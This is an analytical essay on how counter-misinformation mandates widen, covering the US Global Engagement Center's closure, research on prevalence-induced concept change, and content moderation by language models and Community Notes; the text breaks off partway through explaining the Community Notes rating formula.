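# How counter-misinformation mandates widen, and what that means for content moderation by language models

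## What a counter-misinformation mandate is and what counts as drift

A counter-misinformation mandate is the authority of a public body or an online platform to find false or misleading content and to label it, reduce its reach or remove it. Some mandates are set out in a statute or a published rule. Others are unwritten, and an organisation does the work because it seems part of some broader job. Governments and platforms took on much of this work after 2016. First Draft's *One year on, we're still not recognizing the complexity of information disorder online* recounts that many people first noticed the problem after Donald Trump's election that year and the press coverage of fabricated news sites that followed, though it had been building for far longer.

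Several mandates have since widened. Critics tend to see this as censorship growing out of habit, while defenders tend to see organisations keeping pace with a changing problem. They also disagree about facts, such as whether a given mandate widened at all or staff merely applied an old rule badly. Settling these factual disputes requires clear terms and some idea of what evidence to look for.

### Misinformation, disinformation and malinformation

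The usual vocabulary comes from a 2017 report by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. They sorted bad information by falseness and harm. According to the summary on the Council's *Information Disorder* page, misinformation is false but shared without intent to harm; disinformation is false and shared by someone who knows it is false and intends harm; and malinformation is genuine but shared to cause harm, often by making private material public. Wardle and Derakhshan avoided the term "fake news", partly because politicians had begun using it against news organisations whose coverage they disliked, as First Draft explains.

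Slightly different definitions work better for judging mandates. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the sharer's intent. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Malinformation is content based on fact but used out of context to mislead or harm.

Under these wordings all disinformation is also misinformation, but official bodies differ on that point. *Foreign Disinformation* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, reproduces National Intelligence Council definitions that count content as misinformation "regardless of the intent to deceive". *Foreign Influence Operations and Disinformation*, a public page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), used the word only for falsehoods not meant to cause harm. An official using the council's definition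 can call a post misinformation without knowing anything about the person behind it, while one using CISA's needed some view of that person's motive.

A hypothetical post on election day contains a photograph of a school door with a sign reading "Polling station closed", and the caption gives the school's name and the word "today".

Suppose a resident found the picture in a group chat and passed it on without realising that it was four years old. The post is then misinformation, a category in which the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Information Disorder* (2022) includes honest mistakes, outdated statistics and satire that readers fail to recognise. If the account's owner knows the picture is old and posts it to keep the neighbourhood at home, the post is disinformation. Now suppose the picture is recent and the station did close for twenty minutes because of a burst pipe, but the owner cropped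 out the line giving the reopening time. The post is malinformation, even though nothing in it is false. CISA gave a similar example of a video edited to remove important context.

A moderator sees the same post in every case. The cases differ in the date of the photograph and the purpose of the person posting it, and neither is visible in the post. The labels also overlap. The cropped photograph would count as disinformation too under the National Intelligence Council's wording, which covers deliberately misleading material as well as false material.

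Malinformation is the most contested of these terms because it covers true statements. Its definition also varies between bodies. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2024) applies it to information that starts from the truth but "is often exaggerated", which arguably includes some falsehood. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a US free-speech group, argues in *Government attempts to label speech misinformation, disinformation, and malinformation* that campaign advertisements and investigative journalism could easily fit the US Department of Homeland Security's definition, since both publish genuine and often private facts about people in order to achieve something. In 2018 testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, Wardle distinguished leaks meant to cause harm from whistle-blowing for the public good (openparliament.ca, 2018). That distinction is sensible, but somebody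 has to judge the leaker's purpose, and if the judge is a government office, FIRE's objection mostly stands. Malinformation also makes drift harder to measure, because a mandate that includes it from the first day can reach a lot of true speech without widening.

### Who acts, and with what powers

State agencies often respond to false claims only by rebutting them. According to GAO, US embassy officials in Prague noticed a false story spreading on Czech social media in 2022 that Washington planned to move "biolabs" from Ukraine to Czechia, and the State Department's European bureau published a rebuttal. A rebuttal leaves the original post up. An agency can also flag a post by telling a platform that it may break the platform's own rules and letting the platform decide what to do. Flagging can become jawboning, which is informal government pressure on a private company to restrict speech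 that the government could not itself restrict. FIRE takes its account of jawboning from Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who lists bullying, threatening and cajoling as its methods. A friendly email can be flagging or jawboning, depending on what the sender could do to a company that declined.

A government that has statutory power to order a restriction does not need to persuade the platform. Platforms often respond to such orders by blocking the item only in that country. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a figure of over 27 million restrictions on Facebook and Instagram under local law in the second half of 2025, many of them automatic. The restricted items broke a national law but not Meta's own rules.

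Platforms have the direct means to restrict posts and accounts. The European Union's Digital Services Act, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, defines content moderation partly by listing these measures: demotion (showing a post to fewer people), demonetisation (cutting off its income), disabling access, removal, and suspending or closing the account. A label is milder than any of these because the post stays up with a note attached. Suspension is different in kind because it also stops posts the user has not yet written, which nobody has assessed.

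Fact-checkers and rating firms can influence platforms but can't label, demote or remove posts themselves. A fact-checker publishes a verdict on a claim, and a platform may choose to label or demote posts based on that verdict. A rating firm scores a whole news outlet, often for advertisers, so a low score can cost the outlet money even on its accurate articles. When someone sues, a judge can order a platform to take a post down, forbid an agency to pressure platforms, or approve a settlement that binds the agency for years.

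### Five dimensions of drift

A mandate drifts when it comes to cover more speakers, subjects, harms or actions than its original terms did, whether or not anyone authorised the change. A fifth dimension of drift is delegation, in which more people or machines come to exercise the mandate.

A hypothetical Election Information Office has a one-sentence founding order: "The Office's staff shall identify false posts by foreign governments about voting that are likely to cause imminent injury, and shall ask platforms to label them." The scope of each phrase can widen separately.

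| Dimension | Founding order | Later practice (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Foreign governments | The Office reports a retired teacher in Ohio who repeated a foreign claim |
| Subject | Voting | The Office reports posts about vaccine side effects |
| Harm threshold | Imminent injury | The Office reports posts that might leave readers generally confused |
| Action | A label | The Office asks for removal |
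| Delegation | The Office's own staff | A university team on a grant, a contractor or a computer program picks the posts |

A mandate can widen in one respect and narrow in another. An office might start covering health while replacing removal requests with labels. There is no common scale for adding up these changes, so it is more useful to report that the mandate has become wider in subject and milder in action than to give a single verdict.

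Delegation differs from the rest of the list because handing the work to a contractor does not by itself bring new posts within the mandate. It is included because whoever takes over the work may read the same words differently, and because rules that bind an agency's staff, such as those on record-keeping, may not bind a grantee. A change can also consist entirely of delegation. In March 2026, Meta's *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) announced that AI systems would take over more enforcement work over the next few years, that the company would rely less on outside vendors, and that its Community Standards would not change as part of the shift. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models and that the vendors include Accenture. Finding out whether the same posts still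 come down requires checking the moderation decisions, because the standards can stay the same while their application changes.

Citron (2018), in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep*, uses a related term, "censorship creep", for the expansion of speech policies beyond their original goals, and argues that vague terms make it more likely. Her example is "inciting hatred", which could be stretched to cover criticism of the Catholic Church for hiding sexual abuse by priests. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines the parallel idea for data systems as a change in a system's proper activity that is hard to notice and therefore open to dispute, and observes that the phrase implies criticism. "Drift" can imply criticism too, but the definition above is neutral because a mandate may widen for good reasons.

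In political science, "drift" means nearly the opposite. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, use it for cases where the rules stay fixed but their effects change because the world does, as when inflation erodes the value of a minimum wage that nobody updates. If a rule covers posts with more than 100,000 views and the platform grows tenfold, the rule will catch many more posts. Galvin and Hacker would call that drift, but it isn't drift under the definition used for mandates, because the original terms already covered such posts. Their closest terms for mandate drift are "conversion", where officials reinterpret existing rules to serve new purposes, and "layering", where policymakers add new rules on top of old ones. *A Race for the Regs*, an article on US federal rulemaking, uses "bureaucratic drift" for an agency making policy that lawmakers did not want.

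### Authorised expansion, unauthorised drift and uneven enforcement

An authorised expansion happens when the body entitled to widen a mandate does so openly. If the legislature amends the Election Information Office's founding law to add public health, the mandate has drifted in subject, but the change is legitimate in form, whether or not it is wise. If the Office starts reporting vaccine posts without a change in the law, that is unauthorised drift. Uneven enforcement involves no widening. It would occur if the Office reported only false foreign posts about voting, but reported those that favour one party four times as often as equally false posts that favour the other. This may well be the worst of these abuses, and narrowing the mandate's text would not fix it.

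Some changes are hard to classify as authorised or unauthorised. An agency may publish a new reading of an ambiguous word in its statute, and whether that is authorised depends on whether the agency had the power to settle the word's meaning. A platform writes its own rules, so nearly any widening it publishes is authorised, and unauthorised drift can occur only where moderators' practice differs from the published rule.

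Telling these apart takes the founding text, the text in force later, and a sample of actual decisions.

- For authorised expansion, the later text is wider than the founding text, there is a record of the entitled body adopting it, and the decisions fit the later text.
- For unauthorised drift, no valid text covers a persistent class of the decisions, and an earlier sample lacks that class.
- For uneven enforcement, the decisions fit the text, but similar posts met different fates.

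A mandate sometimes has no founding text. GAO found that some US entities, such as the State Department's Global Engagement Center, had specific legal authority to counter foreign disinformation, while others had none and did the work as part of a broader mission. When an entity has assumed its mandate in this way, drift can't be measured against an original boundary. The best substitute is probably the earliest budget request or internal guidance that describes the task, but this is weaker evidence because its author may have had no power to set limits.

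A sample of removed posts can reveal removals that no rule covers, but showing uneven enforcement also requires comparable posts that stayed up. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared labelled and unlabelled posts from Bluesky, a social media platform whose posts and moderation labels are public. The labels cover matters such as pornography, threats and rudeness rather than falsehood, but the same method can be applied to misinformation. The researchers judged 83.7% of 1,000 posts labelled by Bluesky's moderation service to be harmful under its policy. They also judged 34.6% of 1,000 unlabelled posts, chosen for their similarity to the labelled ones, to be harmful. The second figure suggests uneven enforcement, because the service labelled some posts and missed similar ones. The other 16.3% of labelled posts could be mistakes, cases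 where the service went beyond its rules, or differences of opinion. An outsider cannot tell which, because Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow. Showing drift, which is a change over time, also requires an earlier baseline.

Counts can mislead, as two items in Meta's reports for late 2025 show. A software bug very briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. This was error rather than drift, because no rule had changed and no new practice took hold. The measured share of Instagram views going to nudity and sexual content also appeared to rise after Meta changed its reviewer training and workflows, because those changes affected how reviewers labelled the sample. Anyone comparing decisions from two years should therefore have the same people judge both batches against the same rule text.

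### Rules that software can read

Until recently, automated moderation systems learned a written policy only indirectly, through examples. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that engineers trained a traditional classifier on thousands of posts that people had already sorted. The classifier never saw the policy itself, and changing the policy meant training it again. A large language model can read the policy directly, so whoever edits the policy can change the model's decisions the same day, without retraining. In the procedure that *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes, the model receives an instruction, the policy and the post as one input and estimates the probability that the post breaks the policy, which is then compared with a threshold. OpenAI's model also returns its reasoning, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content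 Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a smaller model that accepts a custom policy as free text. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that its own model is slow and expensive to run on everything. Majumdar and colleagues tested several models on 1,000 random Bluesky posts. The best scored 0.60 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards catching harmful posts and penalises false alarms, while Bluesky's deployed system scored 0.22. Only about 27 of the posts were harmful, so the exact gap is uncertain. The researchers also found that adding detailed enforcement rules to the prompt roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged.

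## The case for closing these bodies and the case for keeping them

In December 2024 the US Congress let funding lapse for the Global Engagement Center, the State Department office that countered foreign propaganda. The department moved the staff into a renamed office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed in April 2025. By then the Justice Department had disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the Department of Homeland Security had put CISA staff who worked on foreign influence on leave. Critics had wanted such closures for years because they think these bodies will always expand into domestic speech. Defenders think the government gave up its means of countering foreign influence because of a false accusation.

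Critics and defenders of these bodies agree on more than their language suggests. Among the critics, FIRE accepts that a government may have a responsibility to combat foreign states' subversion campaigns, and Rubio promises to answer false narratives with true ones. Among the defenders, Just Security's *Is the U.S. Abandoning the Fight Against Foreign Information Operations?* calls content control "the dumb approach" for a democracy and prefers exposing foreign operations. So hardly anyone objects to an official publishing a rebuttal. They disagree about whether officials should flag posts and accounts to platforms or pay outside groups to study and rate speech, and about whether an office with that job can stay within its limits.

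### Why critics think drift is built in

FIRE argues that nobody knows the whole truth, so people get closer to it through debate, and an official who rules out a claim may be blocking one that would correct a mistake. Most of its examples come from the pandemic. Anthony Fauci, then President Biden's chief medical adviser, said that vaccinated people would become "dead ends" for the virus, which turned out to be wrong. Meanwhile, Twitter banned Alex Berenson, a journalist sceptical of the vaccines, over a post that FIRE regards as accurate, since the vaccines do not fully stop infection or transmission. According to FIRE, documents from Berenson's lawsuit show that the Biden administration had pressed Twitter to remove him.

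Mistakes like these are harder to contain because the category has no clear boundary. FIRE compares "disinformation" with "hate speech", another label whose meaning depends on who applies it. "Malinformation" makes the problem worse because even accurate statements can fall under it. Younes (2024), a lawyer at the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a group that sues US government agencies, made a moral argument to Congress. She said that the First Amendment treats citizens as capable of weighing competing claims, and that suppressing a lie only drives it to places where nobody contests it. The British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch has opposed its government's monitoring units on similar grounds.

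Critics expect any office that polices misinformation to grow if the category is elastic and no official can apply it neutrally. Rubio (2025), in *To Protect Free Speech, The Censorship-Industrial Complex Must Be Dismantled*, describes how a unit that tracked al-Qaeda's messaging became an office covering all foreign propaganda, and presents this as typical of how Washington turns a good aim into entrenched power. The Washington Times (2025) wrote in an editorial that the Center began with a reasonable mission "like every other government program" before activists turned it on domestic opponents. Reason's *DHS' Crusade Against Misinformation Is Another Example of Anti-Terror Mission Creep* makes the same complaint about the Department of Homeland Security, which started with terrorism and later took on false claims about elections, on the theory that conspiracy theories can lead to violence.

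Funding is said to have the same effect. An office whose budget depends on a problem has a reason to keep finding it, and Rubio describes a "disinformation" industry of grantees with the same interest. That is a fair suspicion about any agency, but Rubio gives no instance of an office loosening its definitions to win funds. The Center also fits the argument poorly. Two people who helped set it up say in Defense One's *Shuttering of State office leaves US largely defenseless against foreign influence warfare* that it was weak from the start, and Congress cut it off anyway.

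The more specific allegations concern how the Center influenced Americans' speech, over which it had no legal power. Rubio says that it sent social media companies lists of thousands of accounts it suspected of spreading foreign propaganda, some of which had only shared articles or followed certain users. It also funded the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that published a list of the ten "riskiest" US news sites, all on the political right, and NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites for reliability. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Sec'y of State Marco Rubio Admits State Dept. Part of Censorship Industrial Complex* (2025) argues that such ratings deprived the outlets of advertising and that the Center had exceeded its statutory mandate, which covered only foreign operations.

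Rubio argued for closure rather than tighter rules because he thinks the mistake was "picking anybody" to police disinformation, so better staff would have made no difference. The New Civil Liberties Alliance also wants guarantees that the Center won't be revived, because the State Department had already continued the Center's work under a new name after Congress stopped funding it. This is probably the critics' best evidence that such an office is hard to stop once it exists.

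Several of these critics had a stake in the outcome. Two conservative outlets, The Federalist and The Daily Wire, joined Texas in suing the State Department over the Center in 2023. The New Civil Liberties Alliance represented the outlets. Hemingway (2025), of The Federalist, mentioned the lawsuit in Senate testimony that attacked rating firms. Rubio published his essay in The Federalist while it was suing the department he ran. The New Civil Liberties Alliance then cited the essay as confirmation of its claims, although Rubio had largely repeated them. The allegations may still be true, but they shouldn't count as several independent findings.

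### What happens when the thing people look for becomes rare

A psychological finding that neither Rubio nor FIRE cites supports the prediction of drift without assuming bad faith. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who are looking for something widen their idea of it as it becomes rarer.

In the simplest experiment, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, the blue share stayed at 50% for 200 dots and then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, students in the second group were calling some in-between dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments did not change.

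The effect persisted when students were warned that blue dots would become less common, and when they were told to stay consistent, even with $10 prizes for the five most consistent students. The researchers estimated that the shift was smaller among students offered money and, oddly, larger among those who got the instruction alone. When blue dots became more common instead, the students counted fewer shades as blue.

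The same thing happened with harder judgements. Forty-eight students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and when threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of the total, the students judged more of the neutral faces threatening. Another 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. When clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

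Levari and colleagues suggest that well-meaning institutions may fail to notice their own success because they judge each new case against a background they have already made cleaner. For example, an office might begin by tackling fabricated notices about polling stations. Once platforms had removed most of these, its staff might start treating exaggerated complaints about queues as the same kind of problem. The harm threshold would have fallen without anyone rewriting a rule or noticing the change.

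That is a real risk, but the experiments only partly support the critics' case. The participants were students working alone, with no written definition to apply and no colleague to check their answers. The effect also requires genuine cases to become rarer, so a critic who says these offices achieved nothing can't easily use it. If falsehoods were multiplying, the experiment with increasing blue dots implies that staff would have narrowed their idea of misinformation. The experiments also don't address Rubio's main complaints, which are about whose speech the Center covered, not how bad a post had to be.

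Feedback can also reverse the effect. One of the researchers on the 2018 study said in a Harvard press release that nobody yet knew what would prevent it (Reuell, *The Problem with Solving Problems*). *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found a partial answer. Lyu and colleagues ran the dot task online, cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%, and in one condition told people after every answer whether it was right. People became less willing to call a dot blue when they got feedback, while the original effect appeared again without it. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had done the feedback round first did not expand the category when the feedback stopped. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study of fingerprint examiners, who showed no shift in either direction without feedback.

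The effect may also depend on what is being judged. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point to studies that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's. They also trained a very small neural network on correctly labelled examples, and it leaned the opposite way, towards the category that had become common.

Officials who judge misinformation rarely get this kind of feedback, because nobody tells them the right answer the next day. The closest they get is a platform's refusal to act on a flag, which reflects the platform's rules more than the truth of the claim. Lyu and colleagues suggest mixing cases with known answers into the workload of people such as radiologists. An agency could do the same, so the experiments support regular checks on staff more than they support closure.

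### The defenders' case

*The Rise and Fall of America's Response to Foreign Election Meddling* (DiResta and Jurecic, 2025) begins with the Russian campaign of 2015 to 2017, in which military intelligence and the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that ran fake American accounts, interfered in US politics. Congress responded with a bipartisan law that widened the Global Engagement Center's remit, and the FBI task force and CISA both date from Donald Trump's first term. On this account, Congress authorised the Center's expansion. Rubio's essay mentions the expansion but leaves out Congress's role, which is a serious omission. Still, Congress's authorisation doesn't settle the New Civil Liberties Alliance's complaint that the Center went beyond even the wider remit.

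Defenders also stress that platforms could decline to act on flagged posts. Much of this dispute is about the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of research organisations that tracked false claims about voting in 2020 and reported some of them to platforms. Jankowicz told Congress in *Statement of Nina Jankowicz* (2025) that the partnership tracked 22 million tweets and identified 2,890 as likely violations of Twitter's terms, and that Twitter took no action on nearly two-thirds of those. DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that the Center sent the partnership only 15 tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The partnership passed nine of them on to platforms, and none of the 15 included a request for censorship.

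These numbers are good evidence that Twitter felt free to turn down a group of researchers. They are much weaker evidence about requests from the White House, which has powers over a company that a university lacks. FIRE's Berenson example involves the White House. Reason, citing The Intercept, also reports that federal officials flagged thousands of posts and that platforms removed or marked many of them. Nor does the small number of tips rebut Rubio's point about lists of accounts, because the Center sent those lists directly to the companies.

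In *America's Information War Self-Own* (The Next Move), her defense of the Center against Rubio, DiResta concedes that it sometimes sent platforms "sloppy lists" of suspected foreign trolls that included real Americans. She says that platforms acted only against accounts that they had themselves found to be fake or in breach of their rules. James Rubin, who led the Center from 2022, told The New York Times that it did not "examine or analyze the US information space" (Scherling, 2025, *The Downfall of the Global Engagement Center and Disappearing Guardrails Against Disinformation*). The two statements could both be true, since Rubio dates the lists to 2020, before Rubin took over. But an office that mistakes Americans for foreigners is handling American speech, even if unintentionally.

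DiResta says that the Center's grants to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index paid for work on foreign disinformation, and that their ratings of US outlets were a separate line of business. Critics could answer that funding one part of a small organisation helps sustain the other. That is probably true to some degree, but hard to measure.

Defenders object most angrily to the accusation of censorship itself. Critics allege a "censorship-industrial complex", which Type Investigations' *How Ideas of a Vast Censorship Network Moved From the Online Fringe* (2026) summarizes as a network of agencies, academics, civil society groups and platforms that suppresses conservative and populist speech under the guise of fighting disinformation. Jankowicz calls this network a fiction that its promoters designed to suppress speech. In 2022 she ran the Disinformation Governance Board, a coordinating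 body in the Department of Homeland Security that, by her account, had no budget, no operational authority and no other full-time staff. The department shelved it within three weeks of announcing it. Researchers then faced subpoenas and lawsuits, and many went quiet. According to DiResta and Jurecic, litigation such as Murthy v. Missouri led the government to stop talking to platforms even about hostile foreign states.

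The Internet Governance Project's *The New Republican Censorship Industrial Complex* (2025) argues that the Trump administration kept the machinery of repression and changed its targets to immigrants, critics of Israel and the liberal press. Jankowicz's example is Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University whose visa Rubio seemingly revoked because of an opinion piece in a campus newspaper. In a way this supports the critics' theory, because if no official is a neutral judge of speech, the officials who closed the Center are not neutral either.

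Some defenders want a new body. *Why the UK Now Needs a National Disinformation Agency*, a 2025 commentary by William Dixon for the British defence think tank RUSI, proposes one modelled on the National Cyber Security Centre, which turns secret intelligence about hacking into advice for businesses and the public. Dixon argues that British departments each handle part of the problem and work too slowly. He points to 2024, when false information set off riots within hours of the killing of three girls in Southport. He would limit the agency to hostile states' operations and give it independent oversight.

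His examples don't fit neatly within that limit, though. He says foreign interference amplified the Southport unrest, so an agency confined to foreign states could have dealt with only part of it, and ministers would be under pressure to let it do more after the next riot. He also writes that modern campaigns succeed mainly by amplifying real but selected material. An agency that took this seriously would spend much of its time on true statements, which is what FIRE fears. The critics' prediction that mandates will widen is most convincing when applied to this proposed agency.

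The defenders also have a personal stake. DiResta helped run the Election Integrity Partnership and worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, one of its founding members. Rubin led the Center, and Defense One relies partly on people who created the Center. These defenders know better than most critics how the work was done, but they are defending their own records.

### What defenders say the closures cost

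Yermak reports in *Who's countering Russian propaganda now?* that Rubin believes closing the Center "disarms" the United States in the information war.

| Body or programme | What happened | What defenders say was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center and its successor | Congress let funding lapse in December 2024; Rubio closed the successor in April 2025 | A 21-country framework for countering foreign operations, and work exposing Russian campaigns in Africa (Just Security) |
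| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | The Justice Department disbanded it in February 2025 | Leads on foreign operations that platforms could use if they chose (DiResta and Jurecic) |
| CISA's election work | Homeland Security put staff on leave in February 2025 | Ten regional election security advisers, and at least one person who worked only on cyberattacks (DiResta and Jurecic) |
| National Science Foundation grants | The foundation ended support for research on combating misinformation in April 2025 | Academic research (Scherling) |
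| Stanford Internet Observatory | It closed its election work under political pressure | Outside analysis of influence operations, with more than 70 studies from 2019 to 2024 (DiResta) |

All of this is lost capacity, but there is much less evidence that foreign falsehoods have done more damage as a result. Defense One cites a poll by NewsGuard and YouGov in which almost a third of Americans believed at least one false claim from Russian state media. The poll came out in the week of the April closure, so it reflects what Americans believed while the successor office still existed, and NewsGuard had received money from the Center. Jankowicz's own organisation found more than 1,100 probably automated accounts on X that repeated Russian propaganda. Some had been running for over a decade, including the years when all these bodies were operating.

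DiResta's research makes it harder still to establish how much harm the closures do. In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the US midterm elections. Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) got no likes. DiResta's rule is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". If most operations reach almost nobody, closing the offices that look for them may do less harm than Defense One's headline implies.

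DiResta and Jurecic reply that operations stay small because somebody catches them early. Between 2015 and 2017, when platforms were not looking for them, thousands of troll accounts built large followings. The argument is plausible, but it rests on one episode. It is also a better argument for platforms' own investigators, who closed the accounts, than for a government office.

The best-supported loss from closing these bodies is outside scrutiny. In 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, of which about 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. Twitter used to share such data with researchers, but X released few details. DiResta writes that politicians were soon talking as if 200,000 Chinese accounts had manufactured the opposition to data centres. A Clemson University researcher who reconstructed part of the network found that it had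 essentially no audience. Independent analysts would have corrected an exaggerated claim about foreign interference, which the critics should want too. The State Department also seems to want some of this work done, since one of its contractors has since advertised for researchers to analyse foreign propaganda and influence campaigns.

### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Part of the dispute is about values, such as how many Americans it is acceptable to flag wrongly in order to catch a Russian network. But evidence could settle several of the disagreements.

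- How many Americans were on the Center's lists, and did any of them lose an account or reach because of it? Rubio says that the lists ran to thousands of accounts and DiResta says that they included some real Americans, but neither gives a number. The lists and the platforms' enforcement logs would answer this.
- Did companies feel free to refuse the government? The partnership's figures cover reports from researchers. The useful comparison would be refusal rates for the same kind of post when the request came from researchers, from an agency and from the White House.
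- What did the grants to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index pay for? Grant agreements and accounts would show whether any of the money reached the domestic ratings.
- Was the flagging one-sided? Rubio says that the partnership "pretty much exclusively" picked out Trump and his supporters. DiResta and Jurecic say that Trump and domestic influencers were the main spreaders of the most viral false claims about the 2020 election. Both could be right, and telling bias from a lopsided supply of falsehoods would take a sample of equally false posts from the other side that nobody flagged.
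- Do foreign operations reach more people now that the agencies have stopped looking? Researchers could compare the audiences of similar networks before and after 2025, but only if platforms let them see the data.

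## The case for binding rules or for handing judgement to users

Platforms still have to decide what to do about false posts after a government office closes, so some people accept that mandates drift and look for ways to limit that drift. On the procedural view, whoever moderates should have to publish rules, give reasons, hear appeals and submit the whole system to review. On the dispersal view, users should judge what is false instead of a central body. The main working example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write and rate short corrections to posts.

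### Moderation as administration

Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that it is misleading to picture moderation as a rough online court, in which moderators apply rules to one post after another. Douek says this common picture leads regulators to demand court-like rights for individual users. The decisions that matter most come before moderators judge individual posts. If a platform lowers the score at which its software removes a post, thousands of harmless posts may disappear overnight, and a successful appeal restores only one of them.

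Douek wants lawmakers to focus on these earlier decisions. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, describes this as learning from administrative law, which governs how agencies make and apply policy, rather than from the courts.

This approach suits drift because drift is a pattern across many decisions. An appeals panel looking at one vaccine post cannot see that the office only began handling vaccine posts last year. *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a response in the Harvard Law Review's online forum, points out that the "standard picture" Douek attacked was only about five years old, and its title suggests that she was unfair to other scholars. But her practical point doesn't depend on whether she was the first to make it.

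### Easy cases, hard cases and language models

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, applies similar thinking to language models and argues that researchers have been wrong to focus on how often a model makes the correct decision. In practice, "correct" means whatever human reviewers decided, and reviewers disagree. Judges disagree too, with dissents in 26 of the 43 free-speech cases Huang counts at the US Supreme Court over twenty years. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show who suffers from the errors. A system that is right 99.99% of the time would still be worrying if most of its mistakes fell on one minority.

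Huang wants platforms to aim for legitimacy instead, meaning that people can accept their use of power as justified. What this requires depends on the case. An easy case, such as spam or a pirated film, has a clear answer, and users want it decided correctly, quickly and openly. Any of four conditions can make a case hard:

- **The context is unclear.** An American may read "Cheesehead" as a friendly name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may know it as a wartime slur.
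- **The rule is vague.** Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews the company's decisions, found that a Meta rule against "support" or "praise" for dangerous people gave no examples of either.
- **Two rules or values conflict.** Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam because it banned child nudity, then restored it because of its historical importance.
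- **The wording of a rule works against its purpose.** Facebook removed a comment calling another user a "cowardly bot" because the word "cowardly" attacked someone's character. The Board agreed that the removal followed the rule, but overturned it for violating Facebook's own values and human rights law.

People will not agree on the outcome of hard cases, so Huang thinks a decision becomes acceptable when it is explained well and users have a real chance to contest it. Many misinformation cases are hard in this sense. An old photograph of a closed polling station is easy to judge once somebody finds the date, but a recent one with the reopening time cropped out is not easy to judge.

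Huang would give language models a supporting role. Older classifiers, which are faster and cheaper, would keep handling settled categories. A language model would screen contested categories, such as hate speech, and refer posts to people when it was unsure or disagreed with a human reviewer. People would decide those cases, using the model for background and to draft explanations, and experts would decide the most important appeals. Meta's plan to give AI systems more of its enforcement work goes well beyond this, so Huang's advice on cost and speed may already be out of date.

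The screening step has a more lasting weakness. Huang acknowledges that models tend to be overconfident, and an overconfident model would treat hard cases as easy ones, which don't require detailed reasons. Huang also reports that models can write good explanations after a person tells them the outcome. This saves work, but those explanations may not give the actual reason for the decision. Huang accepts that a convincing but misleading explanation is no justification, though a user would struggle to recognise one.

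### Fair procedure and bad mandates

The main objection to the procedural view is that good procedure can make a bad mandate look respectable. Suppose a ministry gains the power to remove "material that undermines confidence in public institutions". It publishes the rule, explains every removal, answers appeals within a week and hires auditors, who confirm that it treats all parties alike. It still removes a newspaper article that exposes a corrupt minister, and it can then cite its clean audits whenever somebody proposes repealing the law.

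Defenders of procedure can reply that review can go beyond checking whether a decision fits the rule. In the "cowardly bot" case, the Oversight Board applied standards that rank above the rule and overturned a decision that had followed it correctly. Publishing rules also helps, because people can't campaign against a rule they have never seen, and they need the original text to show that it has drifted.

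This answers the objection only if reviewers can reject the rule itself and choose which questions to examine. A body set up by a platform may lack one or both powers.

### How Community Notes decides what to show

The dispersal view is that users, rather than an institution, should judge posts. On X, for example, a contributor proposes a note on a post and cites a source, and other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's open-source algorithm then selects notes that people who usually disagree with each other both find helpful, rather than simply counting votes. This approach is known as bridging.

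The algorithm does this by predicting every rating. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula for the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

- $\hat{r}_{un}$ is the predicted rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful.
- $\mu$ is the general mean, or how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful.
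- $i_u$, the rater intercept, is this rater's leniency compared with other people's.
- $i_n$, the note intercept, is the helpfulness that remains after the other terms have explained what they can. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) calls it the note's global helpfulness score.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

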